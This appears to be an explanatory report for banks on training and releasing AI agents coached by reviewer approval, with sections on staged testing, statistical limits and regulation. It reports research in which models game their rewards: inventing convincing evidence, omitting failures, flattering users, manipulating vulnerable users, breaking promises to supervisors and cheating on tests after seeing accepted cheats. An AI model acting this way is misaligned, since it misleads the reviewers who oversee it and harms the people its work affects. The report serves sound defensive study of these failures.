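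The trained models' outputs had become harder to judge. The question-answering model invented more convincing quotations and statistics, and it stopped contradicting itself partway through an argument. The trained model's programs had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. Reviewers were no less careful with these programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds, against 540) and writing slightly more tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the reviewer wrote but only 27% of the official tests, while the untrained model's program failed the reviewer's first test but passed 58% of the official ones.

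As a check, Wen and colleagues also rewarded the models for being correct. The models then became more accurate, and reviewers' false approvals rose much less. This is good evidence that the flawed reward caused most of the problem.

The size of the effect is less certain. The paper's list of training inputs for the question-answering model includes the question and the two answers but not the passage. If the model never saw the passage, it had little to reason from, and inventing evidence was one of the few ways it could win approval. A credit agent, by contrast, has the borrower's file. The readers also had three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens, which is too little time to read it properly. Both models were tiny by current standards, and the programming model's training used no verdicts from real people.

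Models have also exploited flawed rewards in other settings. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with built-in loopholes, such as a score that only approximates the goal or a model that grades itself. Models often learned to use the loopholes without being told to.

### Rewarding what the reviewer can see

A reviewer who sees only the memo has to guess what the agent did to produce it. Lang and colleagues analysed this mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). In their analysis, the reviewer scores the expected quality of the work, given what is visible:

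score = Σ P(what happened | what the reviewer sees) × value(what happened)

Training pushes up this score, which can differ from the true value.

Suppose the agent searches the company register for each borrower, and the search fails 10% of the time. A memo is worth 1 if the search succeeded and 0 if it failed. If the agent reports a failed search, the reviewer scores the memo 0. If it doesn't mention the failure, the reviewer assumes the usual 90% success rate and scores the memo 0.9. Training therefore rewards the agent for leaving out the failure, even though the memo is worth 0 either way. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation.

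They also describe a less obvious failure, called overjustification, in which the agent spends effort on convincing the reviewer that good work is good. Suppose the search succeeded, but the reviewer can't be sure of that from a short memo. The memo is worth 1 but scores only 0.9. If the agent attaches 40 pages of search logs, the reviewer is sure but wastes time, so the memo is worth 0.95 and scores 0.95. Training therefore favours the longer memo, even though it is worth less.

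Under their assumptions, Lang and colleagues prove that if the best-scoring agent isn't the best, it must show at least one of these failures. A developer who knows exactly how reviewers fill in what they can't see can sometimes correct for it, but in other cases the feedback still fits several goals equally well.

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons et al., 2024) proves that even an assistant with exactly the same goals as the person it helps must sometimes hide information from them. Missing information in a memo therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the agent learned a bad habit.

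In the register example, the simplest remedy is to show the reviewer the software's log of whether the search succeeded, so that the agent gains nothing by staying silent about a failure.

### When more training makes the result worse

A reward model only predicts approval, so it makes mistakes of its own, and training exploits them. This is called overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings at every stage of training would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model instead and trained smaller ones to imitate its ratings. When they optimised language models against the smaller models, the smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's rose at first and then fell.

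For the simplest method, which generates many outputs and keeps the best-scoring one, the original's score followed this curve:

score = d × (a − b × d)

Here d is the square root of the drift, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. If a is 1 and b is 0.1, the score peaks at 2.5 when d is 5, and all the improvement is gone when d reaches 10. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with log d in place of the second d.

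Bigger reward models and more data gave a higher peak. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, however, were hardly better than chance. The threshold would differ in other settings, but many banks would take years to collect 2,000 comparisons.

Rafailov and colleagues (2024) later found the same problem with DPO, where quality also rose and then fell even though the method needs no separate reward model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) combined several reward models, which reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it because the models shared some errors, much as two reviewers do.

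The experiment by Gao and colleagues treated the large reward model's scores as correct by definition, but in a bank, a model that perfectly predicted reviewers' approval would still give higher scores to memos that gloss over gaps.

### The flattering version of ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was sycophantic, meaning that the model tended to tell people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

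The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. The company believes that its changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had earlier written in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

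The checks before release missed the problem because most relied on similar evidence. The model did well on the standard tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the good results with users. It later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. The problem was clear by Sunday, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

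This is the best-documented case from a product in wide use, but we can't tell from it how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI made several changes at once, including ones involving memory and newer data. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment. Still, a bank could easily repeat the mistake by training an agent on its reviewers' approvals and then asking the same reviewers whether they like the new version.

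Such training can also harm some people without the harm showing up in an average. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating everyone else well. In one example, a model encouraged a recovering addict to take drugs.

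The same formula shows how this could happen in a bank. Suppose 49 reviewers approve 60% of the memos that gloss over a gap, and one lenient reviewer approves 99%. All 50 approve 70% of the memos that flag the gap, and each reviews the same number of cases. If the agent is told who will review each memo and β is 0.05, it glosses over about 1.5% of gaps for the strict reviewers and 97% for the lenient one. Across all the memos, the rate falls from 10% before training to 3.4%, so the bank sees an improvement. The bank can prevent this by hiding the reviewer's identity from the agent, and check for it by comparing error rates between reviewers.

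### Models that aim at their grader

In the examples so far, training strengthens habits that happen to earn approval. A model can also work out what its grader wants and aim for that. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, which people often confuse. Reward hacking means getting a high reward through actions the designers didn't intend. Reward-seeking means reasoning about what will earn a high reward and acting on it. A model that considers cheating on a test but does the work properly because it expects to be caught is reward-seeking but not reward hacking.

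Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model trying to please its grader behaves the same as one trying to do the job well whenever the grader rewards good work. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell the two apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a capability-only training run, with no safety training, and trained copies of each on invented documents. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed the roles.

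The copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that they needed for a programming task. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

| Version of the model | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke the promise about as often before reading any of the documents. The documents therefore mattered mainly when they described a grader that rewards honesty, which made the model keep its word. Its honesty seems to have depended on what it thought would earn a reward. The model showed a similar pattern in a task that tempted it to falsify a report, and when the documents covered only harmless matters of programming style.

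They also tested models that other researchers had trained on programming tasks, where the models had learned to cheat by changing the tests. The trained gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The trained Kimi K2.5 shifted by an average of 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that unspoken reasoning about graders grew during the training of Claude Fable 5. Their own evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run of one model, o3. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried their method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. That could mean Olmo's training didn't produce reward-seeking, or that the method failed.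 Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents many times to get reliable results, and warn that a null result on a new model would be hard to interpret.

Researchers are also trying to explain why the trait would spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) proposes a way to measure which pressures in training make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. An earlier mathematical toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis.

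Suppose a model makes 1,000 practice attempts. If they cover ten kinds of task, 100 times each, a trick that works on only one kind can earn a reward 100 times, but if every attempt is a different kind of task, the trick can earn a reward only once. Working out what the grader will accept can help on all 1,000 attempts in both cases. A bank that trains an agent only on credit memos gives it little variety, but the model it starts from has usually had very varied training already.

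### How accepted cheating spreads without training

An agent can also learn what wins approval by reading other agents' approved work, even if its weights never change. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with more than 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program failed. The instructions prohibited cheating on the tests and required agents to stop and explain if they couldn't do the task as specified.

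When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In the team experiments, agents could open a file of their teammates' earlier programs, where the software had marked each program "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. They wrote their own code, so they had picked up the idea of cheating rather than just copying the text.

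The results varied widely between models. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% in gpt-5.6-luna, which most of the experiments used, and from 17% to 58% in gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Rejecting the cheat gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer approved one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the file also cheated. In another experiment, a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%. Warnings worked much better if they came before the cheat had any label. After an honest agent explained the problem in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat was unlabelled and 82% when the file still marked it as accepted.

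The "accepted" label seems to act as permission, since agents copied the same cheat far more often with that label than without it. The file also shows agents a method that works, which may be why many copied rejected cheats. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the file helps.

Cheating carried over to new problems, but mainly within the same conversation, where 70% of agents cheated on a second problem if they had seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% if they hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly disappeared (39% against 32%).

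Agents also cheated more when they were told how acceptance worked. In one comparison, 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading a sentence that said programs passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. A bank that tells its agent "reviewers approve memos with no open items" may be giving it a similar hint.

The experiments used programming tasks that no agent could complete honestly. A bank can accidentally create such a task with a memo template that requires a sale agreement for every asset sale and has no way to record that the agreement is missing. If an agent fills the field with something vague and a reviewer approves the memo, other agents can find it among the approved examples. The bank should add an "unavailable" option and check each memo against the file before using it as an example.

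### Three ways to limit the damage

The most common safeguard is to limit how far the model can drift, either by raising β or by stopping training early. In the first example, raising β from 0.05 to 0.5 keeps the share of memos that gloss over a gap at 13%. But it limits good changes just as much. A correctly calculated ratio that started in 10% of memos and also raised approval from 70% to 85% would reach only 13% too. Gao and colleagues found that a drift penalty worked much like stopping early, and didn't give a better result for the same amount of drift. Limiting drift gives the bank time to notice a problem, but doesn't change which memos the reward favours.

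Basing part of the reward on facts can change that. Suppose a program compares each memo with the file and subtracts 1 from the reward when it finds a gap that the memo didn't flag. If it catches a random one in five of the memos that gloss over the gap, their average reward falls from 0.85 to 0.65, below the 0.70 for memos that flag it. With β at 0.05, their share then falls from 10% to about 4%. Any catch rate above 15% reverses the incentive.

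However, a real program would miss some kinds of gap more often than others. It might catch every missing tax return but no missing sale agreements. Training would then nearly eliminate the first kind of omission but still raise the rate of the second to 69%. The bank therefore needs to measure how often the program catches each kind of gap.

There is fairly good evidence for rewarding factual accuracy when the facts cover the whole task. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers, the models became more accurate and misled people far less. But rewarding only the choice of answer didn't improve the explanations, which often left readers unsure. Vanguard's search system combined an automatic score with a rubric, but its researchers didn't test whether the result misled anyone. A credit memo also contains judgements that a factual check can't settle.

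The bank can also show reviewers a list of missing documents beside each memo. If they then approved only 65% of the memos that gloss over a missing document, the incentive would reverse in the same way. Reviewers could also judge separately whether the memo is accurate and whether the file is complete, so that the agent no longer loses reward for reporting a missing document.

Training on better-informed verdicts should work in principle, but there is little direct evidence. The reviewer aids in the earlier section had mixed results, and none of the experiments described here trained one model on ordinary verdicts and another on better-informed ones. Wen and colleagues also didn't test more capable reviewers or more detailed feedback. Williams and colleagues tried adding safety training and filtering out bad conversations with a second model. Both sometimes helped, but they could also lead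 to subtler manipulation.

Training can spread good habits too. OpenAI found that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved models' behavior across dozens of tests, including in areas the training didn't cover. So rewarding a bank's agent for flagging gaps might also make it more open about other problems, although nobody has shown this for credit work.

### How far these results apply to a bank

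None of these experiments took place in a bank, so their percentages don't predict what a bank will see. Most banks don't train models on approvals. Adding a few dozen corrections to a memory store puts far less pressure on an agent than scoring hundreds of thousands of its attempts in a large reinforcement learning run. Bank reviewers are also usually professionals who can open the file and may have to answer for a bad loan.

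But a bank can select for approval without any training. Suppose its agent writes six drafts of each memo, and a second model forwards the one that reviewers are most likely to approve. If that model ranks drafts that gloss over gaps above those that don't, it will forward one whenever the six include one. If each draft has a 10% chance of glossing over gaps, that happens 47% of the time (1 − 0.9⁶).

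Choosing between two sets of instructions by approval rate has a similar effect. Suppose one set leads the agent to gloss over 10% of gaps and the other 69%. On files with a gap, reviewers would approve 71.5% of the memos under the first set and 80.4% under the second. In a trial with 500 such files for each set, the second would almost certainly have the higher approval rate.

The results on accepted cheating are probably the most relevant to a small feedback loop, because the effect requires no training and only one bad example. It also depends heavily on the model and the task. The results on reward-seeking matter mostly for the model a bank rents, since its developer's training may have taught it to look for what a grader rewards. But the o3 versions in that study had no safety training, so a released model may behave quite differently.

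A bank can check its reviewers before it uses their approvals. For files with a known gap, it can prepare one memo that flags the gap and one that glosses over it, then send the two versions to different reviewers. With 200 memos of each kind, approval rates of 70% and 85% would differ by 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about eight. With only 50 of each, the margin would be about 16, too wide to be sure the difference is real.

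## Testing a coached agent before release and setting its limits

A coached change can fix the error that prompted it but cause new ones. For example, an overly broad rule about asset sales would cause errors in the car-rental company's case. The bank therefore needs to test each change before the agent uses it on live cases, release it gradually, and be able to withdraw it.

### Accepting a change

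The bank first gives the changed agent a version number, which the software stamps on every memo. The number has to cover everything that affects the output: the model, instructions, policy text, memory store, tools and searchable documents. A memory store that saves lessons automatically makes this difficult, because the agent changes after every case. The bank can instead hold new lessons in a queue and release them in weekly batches, each with its own number.

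In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the data company Scale AI, describe a procedure for deciding whether an agent is reliable enough to use. They track versions of the agent, the task and the scoring method separately, so a firm can tell how much testing to repeat after a change. If only the required accuracy changes, the firm can recalculate from old results. If the agent or its tools change, the firm has to run the tests again, so it must do this after every coached correction.

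The bank next tests the old and new versions on the same held-out cases, which have agreed answers and were not used in coaching. Those answers should come from documents, written rules and specialists who had no part in the coaching. Otherwise the test may only show that the agent has learned what its reviewers like.

Suppose the old version gets 30 of 500 test memos wrong and the new one gets 20 wrong, having fixed 18 of the old errors and made eight new ones. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 8% of the time, so the improvement is likely but not certain. The eight new errors are worth reading because, if most of them involve companies that sell assets routinely, the bank can narrow the rule.

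Once the bank has rewritten the rule to fix those eight memos, it can't test the new rule on the same 500, because a better score might show only that the rule now fits those memos. Chatrath and colleagues require new held-out cases after any change prompted by the results. They also count repeated runs of a case as one case, and treat cases from the same customer as related. Five hundred memos on 100 borrowers therefore provide less evidence than 500 memos on 500 borrowers.

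The bank also reruns old cases that used to pass, including the cases behind every error it has fixed. It should run each one several times, because an agent that gets a case right once may fail it the next time. If a fault appears in 30% of runs, a single run misses it 70% of the time, but five runs all miss it only about 17% of the time.

A staged release begins with the new version working on live cases while staff still use the old version's memos. The bank then gives the new version a random 5% of the work, checks each memo in full, and raises the share if the results stay good. The cases have to be random because a version that gets the simplest borrowers will look better than it is.

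| Step | What it catches | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Version number | Changes that nobody recorded | Staff can't recreate the agent that wrote an old memo |
| Held-out test set | Lessons that don't carry over to new cases | Test scores rise, but random samples of live work show as many errors as before |
| Old cases that used to pass | New errors in work the agent did well | Live errors keep turning up in kinds of case that the set lacks |
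| Staged release | Problems with live files, tools and staff | Approvals rise while independently checked accuracy doesn't |
| Way back | Continuing harm from a fault that every test missed | Nobody has practised it, or it takes days |

The most important warning sign in a staged release of a coached agent is a rise in approvals without a rise in accuracy. Suppose approvals rise from 90% to 95%, but a specialist who checks random samples finds 94% of memos correct both before and after the change. The agent may have become better at winning approval, or the reviewers may be checking less. The bank should pause the release and use seeded errors to test whether its reviewers are missing more of them. It also needs a large enough sample, because a comparison of 400 memos from each version could easily miss a change of three percentage points in either direction.

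The bank keeps the previous version in working order so it can switch back, and decides in advance what would trigger the switch. Triggers could include accuracy on checked work falling below a set level, or a single payment to an unverified account. Restoring the old version prevents new errors of that kind but leaves the faulty memos in the files, where staff can find them by version number.

Restoring an agent doesn't undo what it has done, such as sending a payment, and the restored agent may send the payment again. Wang and colleagues had an AI model analyse 95 failed runs by teams of agents. Returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of them. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. The study concerned restoration within a single task, but the same problem can occur when a bank restores an old version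 of an agent, because if the credit policy is wrong, the old version will go on applying it.

### How much a clean record proves

If an agent makes a material error in a share p of cases, the chance of seeing no errors in n random cases is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The largest error rate that is still plausible is the one for which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time. Setting the expression to 0.05 and solving for p gives

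p ≈ 3 / n

After 100 cases without an error, the bank can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3%. After 500 such cases, the limit is 0.6%.

This assumes that the reviewers would have caught any error. If they catch only a share s, they see errors at a rate of p × s, and the limit becomes

p ≈ 3 / (n × s)

The table uses the 56% detection rate from the earlier example of 1,000 memos.

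| Cases with no error found | Limit if reviewers catch every error | Limit if they catch 56% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 5.4% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.18% |

The correction matters more for errors that are hard to see. Reviewers in that example caught only 20% of the hidden errors, so finding none in 500 memos would show only that the agent makes them in fewer than 3% of cases. Because the bank's figure for s is itself an estimate, the bank should use the low end of the plausible range.

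Finding even one error also weakens the evidence. The 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 with one error and 6.3 with two, so one error in 500 cases raises the upper limit on the error rate from 0.6% to about 0.9%, even if reviewers catch every error.

The formula also requires that all n cases come from the same version of the agent and resemble its future work. A firm that coaches its agent every week and adds up a year of clean results is combining results from about 50 different versions.

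### Utah's acne pilot

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot that is an example of staged release in another regulated field. Nolla Health's AI can issue first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne to adults who haven't seen a doctor. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system uses photographs and structured clinical data and can choose only from approved topical treatments.

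Doctors approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review prescriptions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then check only a sample, though published accounts differ on the details. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) quotes the company as saying that two doctors independently approve each of the first 100. In the last stage, doctors review 10% of prescriptions each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or an escalation. ASCO AI in Oncology describes one doctor in the first stage and a weekly sample in the last. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes the second stage as roughly the next 500 patients, which would make a total of 600.

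If the doctors find no harmful prescriptions among the first 100 patients, the true rate is probably below 3%. If they find none among the first 500, it is probably below 0.6%. Nobody has published a detection rate for these doctors. If it were 56%, as in the bank example, these limits would rise to about 5.4% and 1.1%. Two doctors who each catch 56% would together catch 81% if their misses were unrelated, and the limit after 100 patients would then be 3.7%.

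These limits apply only if the system stays the same. If the company corrects it after the 100th patient, only the next 400 cases count as evidence about the new version, and if none of them contains an error, the limit is 0.75%. Evidence also builds up more slowly in the last stage. With 1,000 prescriptions a month, a 10% sample would take five months to cover as many cases as the first two stages together.

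To move to the next stage, the company has to reach 95% agreement with doctors, have no serious adverse events and get written approval from the state. The agreement target is hard to judge from 100 patients. A system with a true agreement rate of 92% would reach 95 out of 100 about 18% of the time, while one with a true rate of 96% would fall short about 21% of the time. The company says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases, and KSL quotes its medical adviser as saying the company tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Those figures could be reassuring, but agreement doesn't show how often the doctor and the system were both wrong.

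An earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, shows that the agreement rate also depends on who judges. Doctors review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* reports that doctors agreed with 91% of the AI's renewals in the early results, and that the figure rose to 97% after a second doctor's review. If the second doctor looked only at the disputed renewals, they overturned about two thirds of the first doctor's objections. The system would miss a 95% target on the first figure but meet it on the second, so a bank that sets such a target should define in advance whose judgement counts.

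Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that Doctronic's own doctors supplied those results and that the sample was small. Utah has started an independent review. A bank can also have someone outside the coaching team check the agent.

The state also limits what Nolla Health can change. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), all parties must sign any amendment to the proposal, which includes the safety protocol. The agreement gives the company relief from some state rules for 12 months, without endorsing its technology. The company can't use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm from the AI's output. But the state can't waive federal law, and Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot leaves open whether the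 system is a medical device that needs federal review.

### How much human review a reliability target costs

In the Utah pilot, the number of patients determines how much doctors review. A firm can also use the agent's confidence to decide which cases a person sees. Chatrath and colleagues measured the downside of this with 16 AI systems and 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system gave an answer and a confidence level. Answers below a chosen confidence level went to a person, and the rest went through without review.

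The share of cases that end with the right answer is

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

Here c is the share of cases that skip review, a is the agent's accuracy on those cases, and h is the share of reviewed cases that the reviewer gets right.

The researchers used half of the cases to choose a confidence threshold for each system, then tested that threshold, unchanged, on the other half. A system qualified if its result was above the target with 95% confidence. The table shows four systems with a target of 76%.

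| System | Accuracy alone | Cases sent to a person | Accuracy with review | Lower limit | Reviewer accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | Can't qualify |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 76.0% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate alone, but GPT-5.4 needed people to review about a third more cases, because its confidence predicted its mistakes less well. That is 96 more reviews per 1,000 cases, or 32 hours of work at 20 minutes each. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five different confidence levels, and the only threshold that worked sent every case to a person. An agent that gives nearly every case the same score, as Ramp's did, would have the same problem.

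GLM-5.2's result shows why the second half of the cases was necessary. The result was just above the target, but its lower limit was well below the target, even though the researchers had aimed five percentage points higher than the target when choosing thresholds. Across all the targets they tried, 95% of the thresholds chosen with that margin qualified, compared with only 46% of those chosen without it.

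The gap between 39.2% and 29.6% is approximate because each system can be set only to certain thresholds. Two other systems, Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3, were equally accurate without review, and Qwen's confidence was a better guide to whether its answers were right. Yet Qwen needed review of 61.9% of cases and MiniMax only 33.9%, because the nearest threshold available for Qwen was much stricter than necessary. A bank should therefore compare systems at several targets.

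The biggest weakness is that nobody reviewed the cases. The researchers assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right, which also meant that no system could exceed 90% accuracy. At a target of 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of cases to review. The formula can be applied to bank work, but the percentages can't, because clinical records differ from credit files and even 85% accuracy would be far too low for most bank work.

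Suppose a credit agent gets 95% of its memos right. The 70% of memos in which it is most confident skip review, and 98% of those are correct. Reviewers get the other 30% right 95% of the time, so 97.1% of all memos end up correct. Sending the memos that skipped review to the same reviewers would raise accuracy only if they got more than 98% of them right. More review of the same kind won't bring accuracy to 99%, so a bank that wants 99% has to improve the agent or the evidence it gives reviewers.

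### When coaching is the wrong remedy

Coaching usually makes an error less common without ruling it out. That is good enough for problems like a badly organised paragraph, but the bank has better options for errors that must never happen or that a program can detect reliably.

The warehouse sale is a case for an automatic check. Suppose coaching has cut the error rate on memos with a one-off sale from 12 in 20 to one in 20. The bank could coach the agent further, or it could have software do the calculation instead. The software would require a label of "recurring" or "one-off" for each source of cash, with a link to the document, and would calculate the coverage ratio from recurring cash alone. US businesses usually report sales of business property on a particular tax form, so the software could also look for that form and hold the memo until an analyst has classified the sale. Forgetting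 a lesson would then no longer cause the agent to report a ratio of 1.2. Coaching would still help with the parts of the memo that need judgement, such as explaining why the borrower sold its warehouse.

Wang and colleagues' results support using a separate check. In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. More advice to the same agent may not help if it ignores evidence it already has.

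The restaurant's cash deposits are a better case for a narrower permission. Suppose the agent keeps closing such alerts because the owner says business is seasonal. The bank can stop it from closing any alert in which cash deposits of under $10,000 add up to more than $10,000 within two weeks. The restaurant's deposits add up to $38,000, so a person would decide whether to close the alert. The bank's software has to enforce this limit, because stored notes can lead an agent to skip necessary checks. Investigators will get more alerts, including some about honest restaurants.

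A fixed rule also suits the deadline for a suspicious activity report. A calendar program can count the 30 days and warn a manager, so the agent doesn't need to learn to track the deadline.

Sometimes the bank should take the agent off part of the job because it can't show that the agent is safe. Suppose the bank wants to show that fewer than one in 1,000 closed alerts involve laundering, and that a second investigator would catch 20% of the cases the agent missed. The formula gives 3 / (0.001 × 0.2), so the bank would have to reopen 15,000 closed alerts and find no laundering. At 900 closed alerts a month, that would take nearly 17 months even if it reopened every one. The bank should instead let the agent gather records and draft summaries, and have investigators close the alerts.

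### What the law and supervisors require

The European Union's AI Act places its main duties on high-risk systems. These include systems that assess a person's creditworthiness, except those used to detect financial fraud. An agent that writes memos only about companies would probably not count as high-risk, but one that also assesses sole traders or personal guarantors might.

Article 14 requires the developer to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. A reviewer of a coached agent therefore needs the evidence behind a memo and the authority to reject the memo. The article doesn't set a minimum detection rate, so a firm's reviewers could have a well-designed review screen and still miss most errors.

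Article 15, on accuracy and robustness, covers systems that continue to learn after release. Their developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, which the Act calls feedback loops. A bank that trains an agent on approvals of the agent's own memos has created such a loop. It is less clear whether a system "continues to learn" when its memory store grows but its model stays the same. Under Article 43, changes don't count as a substantial modification if the developer planned and documented them at the original assessment, so a coached change outside that plan could require a new assessment.

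The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind. Firms should take the date from the current consolidated text of the Act, since many published summaries still give the original one.

In the United States, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk in 2011. It defines a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. This clearly covers a statistical model that predicts default. An agent that writes a memo fits the definition less well, although the ratios and risk ratings it produces may be covered. The guidance calls for testing by people independent of the developers, continued monitoring, and comparison of predictions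 with outcomes. All three would suit a coached agent, but the 2011 text doesn't discuss language models or specify when adding a lesson to a memory store requires new testing. Supervisors can revise or replace guidance, so a bank should check whether the current version covers generative AI and agents. Other legal duties, such as reporting suspicious activity, apply either way.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority published the Mills Review, on AI in retail financial services, on 6 July 2026. ezbob, which sells lending software, summarises it in *Governance Is Becoming a Capability*. The review makes recommendations to the regulator and creates no new rules for firms. It finds the existing framework sound, including the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and the regime that makes senior managers personally accountable. A lender remains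 responsible for results even when it uses another company's model.

The review describes five roles for a person working with AI: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The right role depends on how risky the action is and how easily someone can reverse it. In its small-business lending example, the AI recommends decisions and underwriters guide the difficult cases. According to ezbob, the review counts a person in the loop as a control only if the firm can state what that person is expected to do, what they see and when they can intervene. For a coached agent, the lender should also be able to trace a recommendation to the version and lessons that led to it. ezbob's summary mentions no minimum accuracy, detection rate or sample size, so lenders would have to choose their own and be ready to defend them.
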